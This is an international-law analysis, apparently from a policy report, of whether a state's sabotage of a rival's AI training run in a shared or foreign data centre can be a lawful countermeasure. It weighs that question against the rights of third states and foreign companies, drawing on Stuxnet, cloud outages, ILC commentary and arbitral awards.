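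The equipment that Stuxnet interfered with came from Siemens, a German company that had no part in the dispute. Siemens had to give customers a tool for detecting the worm and advice on removing it. About two dozen industrial customers reported infections, but none reported that production had stopped. Siemens also had to deal with news reports around the world that associated its products with the attack. There is no reliable figure for what all this cost.

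Stuxnet suggests that a state can limit the damage its malware does to outsiders even when it fails to limit the malware's spread. But this took detailed knowledge of the target's equipment, and it worked because Natanz had an unusual set of machines. In a shared data centre, the target's chips may be identical to those other customers use, so the same method might not protect them.

### Two accidents

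Accidents can show how far a failure spreads when nobody intends harm. On 20 October 2025 a software fault disrupted AWS's oldest and busiest region, in northern Virginia, for about 15 hours, although no building was damaged. The fault erased the internet address of a database service that many other AWS services relied on. Restoring the address took less than three hours, but the other services then needed most of the day to clear the backlog.

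Using several availability zones gave customers little protection, because all the zones in AWS's Virginia region depended on the same database service. Some customers in other regions also had problems, since a few of AWS's worldwide functions run from Virginia. In Britain the outage affected Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. Downdetector, a website where users report outages, received over 17 million reports from more than 60 countries. That number indicates how widely people noticed the outage, but it isn't a count of the people affected, since one person can file several reports and most never file any.

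Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the outage directly cost American companies $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Parametrix left out companies in other countries, and CyberCube counted only losses that insurers might have to pay, so neither estimate measures the total cost to any other country's economy.

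The other accident was a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025, which started while workers were moving backup batteries. The government first announced that 647 systems were offline and later raised the count to 709. Only 96 were in the part that burned, and staff shut down the rest to keep them from overheating. People temporarily lost access to postal banking, digital identity cards and many online public services, and it took about three months to restore everything.

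The fire also destroyed G-Drive, where about 125,000 civil servants stored their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building, which officials attributed to its size. Civil servants could recover some files from their own computers, emails and other government systems, but much of the rest was lost. The loss fell almost entirely on South Korea. A government that stored its only copy of important records in another country's data centre would face the same risk, with less control over the building and its backups.

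### Comparing these cases with AI sabotage

These cases probably overstate how far sabotage usually spreads. The NotPetya and Viasat attacks became famous partly because they harmed so many outsiders. If a state corrupted one company's training data and nobody else noticed, the operation might never become public. The number of such operations is unknown, so the famous cases can't be used to reliably estimate how far sabotage spreads on average.

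We can also learn little from these disruptions about what an AI developer would lose. The AWS regions in the Gulf were general cloud regions, and there is no public sign that the strikes interrupted a frontier training run. Tenants of a large training cluster might also have fewer places to move their work than ordinary cloud customers do, because thousands of spare advanced chips are much harder to find than spare ordinary servers.

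The length of the outage is also hard to plan. In the invented case, both sites come back after ten days. In Virginia, AWS found the fault within hours but still needed most of a day to recover, even though it controlled the whole system and nobody was attacking it. State A would rely on an operator in another country to restart equipment that State A had disabled. If State A damaged the cooling or power supply by mistake, the outage could last months.

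With a working copy in another region, State C's bank might be processing payments again the next day, as Careem was taking bookings. If State D's health ministry kept its only copy on the campus, it would be offline for ten days at best, and State A would probably have no way of knowing beforehand that the ministry had no other copy.

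## Measures directed at one state and their effects on others

In the invented case, State A's dispute is with State B alone, but its operation also stops machines that people in other states own or use. Under the ILC Articles, a countermeasure can harm third parties and still be lawful, provided it doesn't break an obligation that the acting state owes them.

### The rule and its examples

Article 22 excuses an act only "if and to the extent that" it is a countermeasure against the state that committed the first wrong. Article 49 limits countermeasures to the temporary non-performance of obligations "towards the responsible State". The International Law Commission (2007) concludes in its commentary that a countermeasure can be justified only in relation to that state.

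The Commission accepts that countermeasures will sometimes harm outsiders. Its commentary on Article 49, reprinted in the United Nations chapter *Countermeasures*, gives two examples. An injured state might suspend the responsible state's right to send goods across its territory, which could also affect third states. Or it might suspend a trade agreement, which could bankrupt companies that relied on the trade. In both cases the outsiders "cannot complain" if they have no individual rights in the matter.

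A third state that had its own transit treaty with the injured state could complain if the closure stopped its lorries too. In *Corn Products*, the case about Mexico's tax, the tribunal said that a countermeasure can damage an outsider's interests but can't take away its rights. It held that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) gave investors rights of their own, so even a proven American breach would not have excused Mexico towards an American investor. The *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal had considered the same tax a year earlier and treated NAFTA's investment standards as obligations between states. Lawyers can therefore disagree about whether the same treaty gives a company rights of its own.

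The Commission's examples also give State A only limited support, because in both the injured state withholds something of its own, such as access to its roads or its market, whereas State A would be interfering with machines in someone else's building. A trader usually has no right to have a foreign market kept open, but the owner of a server has a much stronger complaint against a government that switches it off.

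Some lawyers doubt that sabotage of this kind can be a countermeasure, because countermeasures are meant to induce the other state to comply. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), a Chatham House paper, argues that it can, because disabling the means of a wrong is sometimes the only way to end it. If this is right, State A's sabotage can qualify as a countermeasure despite its method, but State A is still accountable to the third parties it harms.

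During the drafting, Japan asked the Commission to safeguard the rights of third states that self-defence or countermeasures might affect. James Crawford, who led the work as special rapporteur, agreed in his *Fourth report on State responsibility* (2001) and promised to cover the point in the commentary. The Commission did so clearly for countermeasures, but its commentary leaves open the effects of self-defence on third states.

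### The *Cysne* and the Danube

The Commission cites the *Cysne* award (1930) as a clear expression of the principle. A German submarine sank the *Cysne*, a Portuguese merchant ship, in 1915, when Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. Germany defended the sinking as a reprisal for British violations of the law of naval warfare. The tribunal held that a state may take reprisals only against the state that provoked them, so Britain's conduct could not excuse what Germany had done to Portugal. It added that a legitimate reprisal may affect the nationals of an innocent state as "an indirect and unintentional consequence".

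The *Cysne* award concerned armed reprisals in wartime, whereas countermeasures may not involve force. The International Law Commission still considers that the award's principle applies to countermeasures, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed it in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997).

That case began when Hungary abandoned its part of a joint project to build dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The ICJ held that a countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong by another state and must be "directed against" that state. The diversion met both conditions, since Hungary had broken the treaty and was the state targeted, but it was unlawful because it was disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

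The ICJ's judgment is strong authority that a countermeasure must be directed against the responsible state. It gives little guidance on hard cases such as a shared data centre, because the court did not have to decide how the law would apply if the diversion had also broken an obligation to a country further downstream.

### What "directed against" means

The phrase could refer to the state the acting state is trying to influence, the owner of what it disables, or the state whose rights it violates. These readings give different results in the hypothetical case.

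| Test | Campus in B | Site in F |
|---|---|---|
| The acting state's aim | Directed against B | Directed against B |
| The property it disables | Directed against the operator from E | Directed against whoever owns the machines |
| The obligation it breaks | B's breach can excuse A towards B, but not towards C, D or E | B's breach can't excuse A towards F |

A test based on **the acting state's aim** would be the easiest for State A to meet. Because A wants to stop B's project, it could describe everything that happens at either site as a side effect of a measure against B. Such a test would let a state excuse harm to almost anyone by pointing to its intended target. Germany could have made the same argument about the *Cysne*, since its quarrel was with Britain, but the tribunal still held it responsible to Portugal.

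A test based on **the property that the acting state disables** is too strict in some cases and too generous in others. A company from E operates the whole campus, so this test would prevent State A from taking a countermeasure there even if B's project were the only tenant. Governments and lawyers generally allow more than that. Chatham House considers that a countermeasure may affect a privately owned server if the responsible state is using that server for a wrongful cyber operation. Denmark's 2023 position, which NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) reproduces in *Countermeasures*, leaves room for some action against non-state actors as part of a countermeasure.

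The property test would be too permissive if State B's government owned servers in State F. Disabling them would count as a measure against B alone, even though State A would be acting on F's territory. The test is also hard to reconcile with *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, where Czechoslovakia owned the canal but the ICJ still treated the diversion of the Danube as directed against Hungary.

A related objection is that a measure isn't directed at one state if it affects everyone alike, as a power cut does on a shared campus. The European Communities raised this point in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over Mexico's tax on soft drinks, noting that the tax applied to products from any country, not just the United States. Mexico had not defended the tax as a countermeasure under general international law, and the panel decided the case on other grounds, so the argument remains untested.

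The test that best fits the commentary is to whom State A owed the duty it broke. A owed B a duty to leave facilities on B's territory alone, including the campus, and B's earlier breach can excuse A for breaking it. If A also owed D a duty to leave the records of D's ministry alone, B's breach is no excuse, because D has done nothing wrong. The same is true of any duty A owed F about the site on F's territory, though lawyers disagree about which cyber operations would break such a duty.

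The Commission consistently frames countermeasures in terms of obligations. It describes the effect of a countermeasure as "relative" and treats harm to an outsider as incidental only where there is no "independent breach" of an obligation to that outsider. In one example in *Countermeasures*, a state tries to pressure another state by retaliating against officials of an international organisation that has offices in its territory. The Commission explains that this cannot be a countermeasure, because the state owes the relevant obligation to the organisation and not to the state it is trying to pressure.

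The acting state's aim still matters in a limited way. If State A disabled the site in F to force F to expel B's project, it would be acting against F and would need a wrong by F to justify the measure. According to *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a report by European and Chinese legal experts (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a third state commits a wrong if it knowingly lets others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. If a harmful cyber operation comes from servers in such a state, the injured state can take countermeasures against that state as well.

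State A might try to extend that argument to AI training. It would have to show that B's use of the site violated A's rights and that F knew about it. Renting out chips does not prove either, particularly if the customer rents through a shell company and the operator cannot see what it is training.

### One shutdown, lawful and unlawful

On this view, the shutdown can be lawful towards B and unlawful towards F. According to Chen and colleagues, a state whose countermeasure violates a third state's rights must stop, offer guarantees that it won't do it again, and make reparation. The third state also gains the right to take countermeasures. State A's attempt to enforce one obligation could therefore give F, and perhaps D, legal grounds to retaliate against it.

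State A's wrong to F probably does not also remove its excuse towards B, though this is less certain. In its commentary on Article 49, the Commission says only that the act remains wrongful "as against the third State", which fits better with the idea that the excuse is relative. But in its commentary on Article 22, it explains that indirect effects do not take a countermeasure outside the article if they involve no independent breach. One could infer that effects which do involve a breach take the whole measure outside it, and that B could then complain about the harm to F.

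The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is worded more strictly than the ILC Articles. Experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre wrote this non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations. Its Rule 25 prohibits a countermeasure that violates a legal obligation owed to a third state or another party. The rule distinguishes, as the Commission does, between violating an outsider's rights and merely causing it loss. But a state following the manual would have to drop a plan that broke an obligation to F, whereas under the ILC Articles it might go ahead and remain responsible to F afterwards. In practice the difference may be small, since neither approach makes the breach lawful.

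Austria and the Czech Republic both published detailed positions on cyber operations in 2024, which are in CCDCOE's collection. Both list the usual conditions for countermeasures, including proportionality and the ban on force, but neither discusses harm to third states. Canada stated in 2022 that countermeasures must be directed at the responsible state, but did not explain what this means for shared systems. Brazil warned in 2021 of "miscalculated responses against innocent actors", but it was referring mainly to states that blame the wrong attacker. These positions do not suggest that governments have agreed on either a looser or a stricter rule for cyber operations.

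### Harm that the acting state foresees

The Commission's examples suggest that State A keeps its excuse even if it knows that outsiders will suffer. Any government that suspends a trade agreement knows that some traders will lose money, and the Commission still describes their losses as incidental. The *Cysne* tribunal's word "unintentional" might suggest a stricter rule, but a state can know that harm will follow without wanting it.

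State A might instead pick the campus because it has foreign tenants, hoping that their complaints will push B to give in. The harm to them is then part of the plan rather than incidental. Each outsider's legal position still depends mainly on its rights. State A might deliberately cause the bank in C to lose money without breaking any obligation to C, yet break an obligation to D by accidentally cutting off its ministry. Intention matters more where an obligation forbids only deliberate harm.

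Chatham House points out that a state may not have broken the obligation at all if the effects on third parties were so unforeseeable or remote that it did not legally cause them. State A could hardly argue this about the other tenants on the campus, because anyone who cuts the cooling to a shared building can expect everyone's machines to stop, even without knowing who the tenants are.

A state can more plausibly argue that the harm was too remote when its malware escapes to a country with no connection to the targeted project. But after Stuxnet and NotPetya, a government that releases self-spreading code would find it hard to claim that it did not foresee the spread.

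### Outsiders' losses and proportionality

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and "the rights in question". The Commission reads the last phrase broadly, to include the rights of both the injured and the responsible state. It adds that the position of other affected states "may also be taken into consideration". The word "may" leaves it unclear whether a tribunal must consider their position.

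Chen and colleagues leave open whether indirect effects on third states should count, though the European members of their group are inclined to think they should. The Czech Republic's 2024 position suggests they should not, because it refers only to "the rights of the injured State that were violated". But this wording may just be a loose summary of Article 51, so it would be risky to treat it as a considered rejection of the Commission's view.

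*Archer Daniels Midland* offers some support for counting harm to outsiders. The tribunal held Mexico's tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pressed the United States through other measures that did not impair the protection of investors. However, the investors were American, and Mexico had accused the United States of the first wrong. The case shows that a tribunal can consider harm to private companies when judging proportionality, but it does not settle the position of a bank in C.

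Tribunals also measure proportionality only roughly. In the *Air Service Agreement* case (1978), France had stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by moving to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal compared the airlines' losses but also considered how important the principle at stake was to American air transport policy. It found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate, although its economic effect was somewhat more severe than that of the French action.

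If tribunals took the same approach to AI, the result would depend heavily on what B had done. If B had broken a treaty limit meant to prevent a catastrophe, ten days of lost banking in C might seem minor by comparison. But if B had only missed a deadline for reporting its training runs, the same losses could make the shutdown excessive, even if B's own loss was modest.

A tribunal would have to decide which losses to count. The data center operator's lost rent is easy to measure, but the harm to its customers' customers can be much larger, as it was after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The state planning the sabotage would have to make this judgment before it acted, with little information about who used the data center or whether they had backups.

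Proportionality also protects outsiders indirectly, because it determines whether State A is excused towards B. If C's losses make the shutdown disproportionate, B gains a legal claim, but C may still have none. Even if the shutdown is proportionate, State A has no excuse for violating F's rights.

### Whether states must limit the harm

The *Cysne* tribunal remarked that an injured state "will always endeavour to avoid or to limit as far as possible" the harm to innocent states' nationals. The history of cyber operations suggests that this prediction was too optimistic. It would matter more if states also had a legal duty to avoid or limit such harm.

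The text of the ILC Articles gives little support for a separate duty. The Commission quotes the tribunal's remark in its commentary but did not make it a condition for taking countermeasures. It did include a similar condition that countermeasures should be reversible where possible, and it expects a state with several lawful and effective options to choose a reversible one. It could have included a matching rule about harm to outsiders but did not.

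Better arguments support a limited duty based on proportionality. If State A could stop the training run by suspending the project's account, it would struggle to justify cutting the power to the whole campus. In *Archer Daniels Midland*, Mexico lost partly because it had less harmful options, which supports this reasoning. In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, the Chinese members of the expert group go further. Because harm can spread and grow quickly online, they think an injured state should prioritize measures with minimal incidental impact on other states, or take steps to reduce the damage. This expert recommendation would need support from governments to become law.

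Even without a separate duty, State A has a strong legal reason to be careful, because it cannot reliably avoid breaking an obligation to D unless it knows that D's records are on the campus and leaves them alone.

### Separate sites and remote sites

The target state can also reduce the harm through where it builds its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large ones away from cities. Distance protects city residents from a fire or explosion, and from losing electricity if an attack disables a power station that also serves them. It doesn't protect C's bank or D's ministry, which reach the data centre over a network. A remote data centre with foreign tenants therefore creates almost the same legal problem for State A as one in a capital.

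Giving the AI project its own site would help more. The Viasat attack is an encouraging precedent on a smaller scale, since customers on a separately run part of the same satellite service stayed online. If B moved its project to a dedicated campus with its own power and cooling, a shutdown there would probably not harm C or D. The company from E would still lose money if it operated the campus, and sabotage of a dedicated site in F would still take place on F's territory.

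Separation can also be hard to maintain, because an owner can rent out spare chips or change a site's use, as happened with Colossus 1. Other governments would need regular inspections to know that a site was still dedicated.

B has little reason to separate its project voluntarily, because separation makes the project easier to attack. The law of countermeasures does not require separation. The law of war has rules about keeping military targets away from civilians, but they apply to armed conflict. A treaty on AI could require separation in peacetime, perhaps in exchange for promises not to interfere with sites that pass inspection.

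State A can get some of the same benefit by choosing a method that affects only the project's account or data. This would greatly reduce the losses at both sites. F might still have a complaint, since State A would have interfered with a facility on F's territory without permission, but F would have much less damage to claim for.

### Foreign tenants as a shield

These rules seem to give a wrongdoing state an easy way to protect itself. State B could offer cheap hosting to foreign ministries and run its AI project in the same data halls. State A could not then shut down the campus without violating the rights of states that had done nothing wrong, and each additional government that State B hosted would make the project safer.

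D keeps its rights whatever B's motives were. D may have chosen the campus because it was cheap and reliable, without knowing about the AI project. If B's scheme could cancel State A's obligations to D, one state's misconduct would strip another of its legal protection. The *Cysne* tribunal rejected that result when it refused to let Germany rely on Britain's conduct to justify its actions against Portugal.

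Foreign tenants give State B legal protection only where State A owes their states an obligation. A hundred foreign companies with no relevant rights might therefore protect B less than one foreign ministry would. The companies' losses could still matter to proportionality, but they would not automatically make the shutdown unlawful. If the legal excuse for the shutdown applies only between A and B, A's duty to repair the harm to State D would not give B a claim of its own.

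State A can also put pressure on B without touching the campus. The Commission decided not to require that a countermeasure involve the same obligation as the original breach, or a closely related one, so A could freeze B's assets or suspend a trade agreement. Both measures might hurt outsiders, but they are less likely to interfere with other governments' records.

The Commission included an exception for urgent cases in Article 52 because, as *Countermeasures* explains, a wrongdoing state might move its money out of the injured state's banks before the injured state could freeze it. The exception reduces the protection of the state that committed the wrong but does not affect anyone else's rights.

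State A could also ask the outsiders for help. If F consented to the shutdown, State A would need no other excuse towards F. F might even close the site itself, although it would have to consider its obligations to B and the site's owner. Dias concludes that third states may aid or assist an injured state in taking its own countermeasures. D could move its records if State A warned it in time, but the warning might also reach B.

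The objection is strongest when B's project is close to completion and these alternatives are too slow. A trade suspension that takes a year to work would do little to stop a training run that will finish next month. If the only quick option is to disable the whole campus, State A cannot use the law of countermeasures to excuse violating the rights of D or F. It would have to meet the stricter conditions for a plea of necessity, or act anyway and accept that it had wronged them.

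## Which rights of a third state sabotage can break

Under the International Law Commission's *Countermeasures*, third states without "individual rights in the matter" bear their own losses, but the text doesn't list which rights would count. States C, D, E and F each have to find one elsewhere in international law. The strongest candidate is a state's sovereignty over machines on its own territory. Lost business is the weakest basis for a claim because causing it normally doesn't violate any right.

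### Sovereignty over machines on a state's territory

Under customary law, each state has exclusive authority over its territory, and governments broadly agree that this covers data centres, including private ones. If State A sent a team into State F to cut the power to the second site, it would clearly violate F's sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether A would also violate F's sovereignty if its hackers shut down the same site from A's territory.

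More than 100 states have published a position on international law in cyberspace, alone or through a body such as the African Union, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), by the international lawyer Kurosaki, finds three broad views among governments: that any unauthorised access violates sovereignty, that only certain harmful effects do, and that sovereignty may not be a separate rule in cyberspace.

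France and the African Union take the strictest view, that a state violates sovereignty as soon as it enters computers on another state's territory without permission, even if nothing stops working. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) quotes the African Union's common position, which covers 55 states. The African Union also denies that a state may exercise enforcement powers on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity from there. On this view, F could complain about A's first unauthorised login without having to prove that any customer lost service. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) defends the strict view and applies it to spying, so A might violate F's sovereignty just by searching the site's network for B's project.

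Most Western governments require more than access. Like the majority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts, they look for physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with government functions. A shutdown causes a loss of functionality, but they disagree about how serious the loss must be. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* reprints statements by 24 governments, none later than 2022, which show the range:

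- Norway considers that encrypting data so that nobody can use it for a substantial period may be enough.
- Germany accepts that substantial software failures may count, but excludes negligible ones.
- Canada looks for significant harm similar to physical damage, such as having to replace parts. It thinks an operation that only forces a reboot or a reinstallation is probably lawful.

If A used software to lock the chips in F and unlocked them after ten days, F would have a good complaint under Norway's test and a less certain one under Canada's. Canada also considers disruption to economic activity, which would strengthen F's complaint if many local businesses used the site.

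New Zealand leaves room for necessary, "minimally destructive" measures against malicious cyber actors, a position it repeated in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. A might try to rely on this, but a developer training a model on rented chips is not obviously a malicious cyber actor, and a ten-day shutdown is hard to describe as minimally destructive.

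Britain's Attorney General said in 2018 that he could not derive a specific ban on cyber operations from the general principle of sovereignty, beyond the existing ban on intervention. The government kept this position in 2021 and 2022. The United States accepts that some remote operations in another state's territory could violate international law even if they fall below the threshold for force or intervention, but it has not explained which ones.

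In Britain's view, F would have to show that A had intervened in F's affairs, which requires coercion. A is trying to coerce B, so F would have to argue that A had also taken away F's freedom to decide which computing businesses it hosts. That argument is possible but has little support so far.

The method of sabotage can matter as much as the amount of harm. Kurosaki points out that an attacker can steal a model or corrupt its training data without stopping the system, so a test based on effects may not cover these acts. If A quietly corrupted B's training data at the site in F, the other customers would lose nothing, and F might have a complaint only on the strict view. If A shut down the whole site, F would have a stronger complaint, but the other customers would be worse off.

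Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict view, partly because governments increasingly want legal protection for their own AI systems. Austria's 2024 position gives him some support, since it treats spying on a chip manufacturer's network as a violation of sovereignty. But Just Security, a legal commentary site, finds it unclear whether Austria would say the same about other harmless intrusions. China is also pressing for more protection, and in July 2026 it submitted a paper to the UN that added "digital sovereignty" to its long-standing idea of cyber sovereignty, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026).

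These statements are only part of the evidence for custom. Custom also depends on what states do, and states continue to break into each other's networks. Kurosaki replies that a state that breaks a rule and denies doing so does not weaken the rule, because it never claims a right to act that way. This is a fair answer where states deny the intrusion, but some former officials have openly defended spying as normal.

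In a real dispute, F would probably begin by citing A's published position. A government that has told the UN that any unauthorised access is unlawful would struggle to defend its access to F's data centre. Britain could defend the same conduct more consistently, but it would have less legal protection if someone sabotaged a data centre in Britain.

### Effects felt in another country

State C's complaint is harder to make because A never accessed a computer in C. The bank's payment system runs on the campus in B, and people in C notice only that their payments fail.

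The African Union's rule on unauthorised access doesn't help C because it concerns infrastructure on a state's own territory. France's 2019 position is more useful because it also covers "any effects produced on French territory by digital means". Italy considers that sovereignty prohibits cyber operations with harmful effects on another state's territory, wherever the attacker is. Canada counts unintended effects as well as intended ones, so under its view A could not defend itself by saying it was aiming at B. CCDCOE's collection includes all these statements and notes a softer English version of the French one, in which such effects only "may" be a breach.

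Customary law is unlikely to go as far as the stronger French wording, which, taken literally, would cover a single failed card payment in Paris. If every economic effect in C violated C's sovereignty, the Commission's rule that outsiders must accept incidental losses would apply to very little. A government that replied that hacking is different from suspending a trade agreement would still need to explain why C should have a right against one and not the other when the harm in C is the same.

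The scale of the disruption probably matters most. If customers of one bank have to use another card for ten days, Germany and Canada might consider the effects negligible. If the bank processes most of C's salaries, C has a better argument. Poland treats serious adverse effects in a state's territory as a violation even if they are limited to cyberspace. The Czech Republic includes infrastructure disruption that significantly affects the economy, but it refers to operations "in a State's territory", so A could reply that the infrastructure was in B.

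Governments have been cautious about making such claims. When the EU condemned the Viasat attack in May 2022, it called Russia's behaviour irresponsible but did not accuse Russia of violating German or French sovereignty. Germany and France had a stronger legal case than C would have, because the attack disabled modems inside both countries.

### Government data in another country

State D has a better case than C, even though its health records are also in B. Many governments consider that interference with a state's government functions can violate its sovereignty even if no machine is damaged. Canada includes health care among these functions. It gives the example of an operation that puts patients' health or lives at risk by blocking access to their records, which is close to what happens to D. Norway and Poland also count operations that stop public bodies from using their data or systems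 as interference with government functions.

State A's best reply would be that it did nothing in D's territory. The usual starting point is the 1928 *Island of Palmas* award, which described sovereignty as a state's exclusive right to exercise its functions within its own territory. D could answer that its hospitals treat patients at home and that only the storage is abroad. Canada's example leaves open where the records are stored. In 2020, Israel asked whether a government has a sovereign interest in data that it keeps on a private company's servers abroad, but it did not answer the question.

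D's complaint would also depend on how much the sabotage disrupted its hospitals. If they had local copies and treated everyone as usual, the interference might be too small to support the complaint.

Even Britain might accept that an attack on health services can be unlawful. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, said that disruptive cyber operations could amount to prohibited intervention in areas including essential medical care and economic stability. But D would still have to show coercion, and A was not trying to make D do anything.

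### Diplomatic archives and data embassies

Diplomatic law protects some government files much more firmly. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), an embassy's archives and documents are inviolable wherever they are, so the state hosting the embassy must not interfere with them. CCDCOE's *Scenario 02* applies this protection to electronic data from embassies and consulates, regardless of where the servers are.

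Article 50 prevents a state from using countermeasures to excuse a breach of the duty that protects diplomatic and consular agents, premises, archives and documents, even when they belong to the state that committed the first wrong. The Commission explains in *Countermeasures* that embassies keep communication open between the two sides. It also cites the International Court of Justice's judgment on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, which held that diplomatic law already provides remedies for abuse, such as expelling a diplomat.

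Suppose D's embassy in State A also keeps its files on the campus. A hosts the embassy and directly owes it the duty to respect the files' inviolability, so A could not excuse interfering with them as a countermeasure. If the files came from D's embassy in another country, A could argue that the duty falls mainly on that country. A might also argue that making files unavailable for ten days does not violate their inviolability, because the rule developed mainly to prevent searches and seizures. That argument would be much weaker if the files were permanently lost.

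This rule does not protect the health ministry's patient records, because they are not embassy archives. A government that wants similar protection for its ordinary records has to negotiate it. Some have done so by setting up "data embassies", which are servers abroad that the host state agrees to treat in some ways like an embassy. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg holds records including its population and land registers, according to *Critical Digital Sovereignties*.

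Under a 2017 agreement with Estonia, Luxembourg promised that its officials would not enter the premises in Luxembourg that host Estonian government data, or search that data, without Estonia's permission. If another state disabled the servers there, Estonia could not bring a claim against it under the agreement, because a treaty can't impose obligations on a state that has not joined it.

CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law* includes a statement by Austria suggesting that customary law may sometimes protect such infrastructure too. A customary rule would bind A, but the only practice so far is a few agreements, which are weak evidence that one exists. Even without such a rule, Estonia could object to the interference with its government functions, and Luxembourg to the violation of its territory. A could hardly claim that it did not know whose data was there.

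Gulf states want to attract foreign data with similar promises. In 2018 Bahrain adopted a law that applies a foreign customer's national law to data the customer keeps in Bahraini data centres. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments run data centres there under their own laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors* explains that the host of such an arrangement attracts investment but has to accept some intrusion into its sovereignty.

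These laws mainly protect foreign customers from the host's own courts and police. They would not make a site safer from a third country's sabotage, and Bahrain's law did not prevent data loss in AWS's region there. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* advises governments to identify critical services and data before deciding what to keep at home and what to copy or run abroad. A second copy at home would be more reliable for D's health ministry than any right it might have against A.

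### Property of foreign companies

State E's complaint is about its operator's machines. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 16, which covers states that help others commit wrongs, gives the example of helping to destroy property that belongs to "nationals of a third country". The Commission assumes that destroying such property can be wrongful but does not explain which obligation the destruction would break.

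Customary law has long protected foreigners' property, but mainly against the government of the country where the property is. E's operator has its machines in B, and A is attacking them from outside. The clearest precedents for liability in that situation involve armed force. In the *Cysne* case, for example, Germany broke rules of the law of naval warfare.

The *Romano-Americana* dispute is closer to AI sabotage. During the First World War, Romania destroyed an American company's oil storage and other facilities as Germany prepared to invade. The United States first claimed against Britain, arguing that it had compelled Romania, its weaker ally, to destroy them for Britain's strategic purposes. Britain replied that it had only used persuasion and advice. According to the Commission, the two governments disagreed about whether Britain had compelled Romania, not about whether a state is responsible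 for an act it compels.

The dispute shows that a government may bring a claim against a distant state over the loss of its company's property in another country. But this was a diplomatic claim rather than a court ruling, and it concerned physical destruction. If A burned out the operator's chips, E could make a similar claim with some confidence. If the chips were idle for ten days and then worked normally, E's claim would be weaker, because the harm would be closer to lost business.

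Under Article 16, a state that helped A could also be responsible. Suppose another government gave A a way into the operator's network, knowing what A planned to do and intending to help. If the shutdown broke an obligation to E that also bound the helper, the helper would be responsible for its contribution. This could discourage allies from helping even if A was willing to take the legal risk.

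### Investment treaties and the Mexican sweetener cases

An investment treaty sets standards for how a country treats investments by companies from another country. It usually lets those companies bring claims before an arbitral tribunal.

The Mexican tax at issue in *Corn Products* and *Archer Daniels Midland*, introduced in 2002, added 20% to soft drinks that contained sweeteners other than cane sugar. This hurt American companies that sold high-fructose corn syrup in Mexico. When they claimed compensation under NAFTA, Mexico defended the tax as a countermeasure to American breaches of the treaty, including restrictions on Mexican sugar.

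The tribunals disagreed about whether a countermeasure against the United States could defeat an American company's claim:

| Award | Who holds the treaty's substantive rights | Can a lawful countermeasure defeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| *Archer Daniels Midland* (2007) | The investor's home state | Yes |
| *Corn Products* (2008) | The investor | No |
| *Cargill* (2009) | The investor | No |

Arthur Rovine, one of the three arbitrators in *Archer Daniels Midland*, thought that investors held these rights directly. Mexico lost the case anyway, because its tax was disproportionate and because, as *Countermeasures* records, the tribunal found that Mexico had not adopted the tax to induce the United States to comply.

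Two of the three tribunals therefore protected the investor even against a valid countermeasure, although their awards do not bind later tribunals. The disagreement matters most for companies from the responsible state. If A broke an investment treaty with E, it could not excuse the breach as a countermeasure on either view. A company from E would keep any rights of its own, and if the rights belonged to E instead, E had committed no wrong that would justify A in breaching them.

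In *Corn Products*, Mexico also could not establish an American breach, because the United States was not a party to the case and so the tribunal had no power to judge its conduct. If a company brought a claim against A, the tribunal might likewise be unable to decide whether B had broken its obligations.

E's operator is unlikely to be able to bring an investment treaty claim against A, because these treaties usually cover only investments in the territory of the state being sued. The sweetener companies had businesses in Mexico and sued Mexico. E's operator has invested in B, so a treaty between E and A would not normally cover the campus. A treaty between E and B might cover it, but would not bind A.

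Tribunals have applied this limit even when a government's actions caused harm across a border. In *Bayview v. Mexico* (2007), water users in Texas claimed that Mexico had kept water that should have reached them through a shared river system. The tribunal rejected the claim because their investments were in Texas, not Mexico. For a similar reason, Canadian cattle producers lost a claim over a closed American border in *Canadian Cattlemen v. United States* (2008).

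Several tribunals have made exceptions, applying an investment treaty between Russia and Ukraine to property in Crimea after Russia took control there. But a remote shutdown would not give A that kind of control over B or F. An investment treaty would matter more if the operator also had a data centre in A and A seized it to stop the operator from serving B.

### Human rights outside a state's territory

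Human rights belong to individuals, and B's wrongful act does not remove its residents' rights, so a patient in B could have the same complaint as a patient in D. If A is obliged to protect the patients' fundamental human rights, Article 50 prevents A from excusing a breach as a countermeasure.

Courts and governments disagree about whether a state has human rights obligations to people it affects abroad. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade were not within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed it. Under that approach, people who lose a service to a remote cyberattack would have even less chance of a claim. The court took a broader view of jurisdiction over military attacks in its 2025 judgment on Russia's war in Ukraine, but that case concerned a large-scale invasion, which is very different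 from a brief cyber operation against a data centre.

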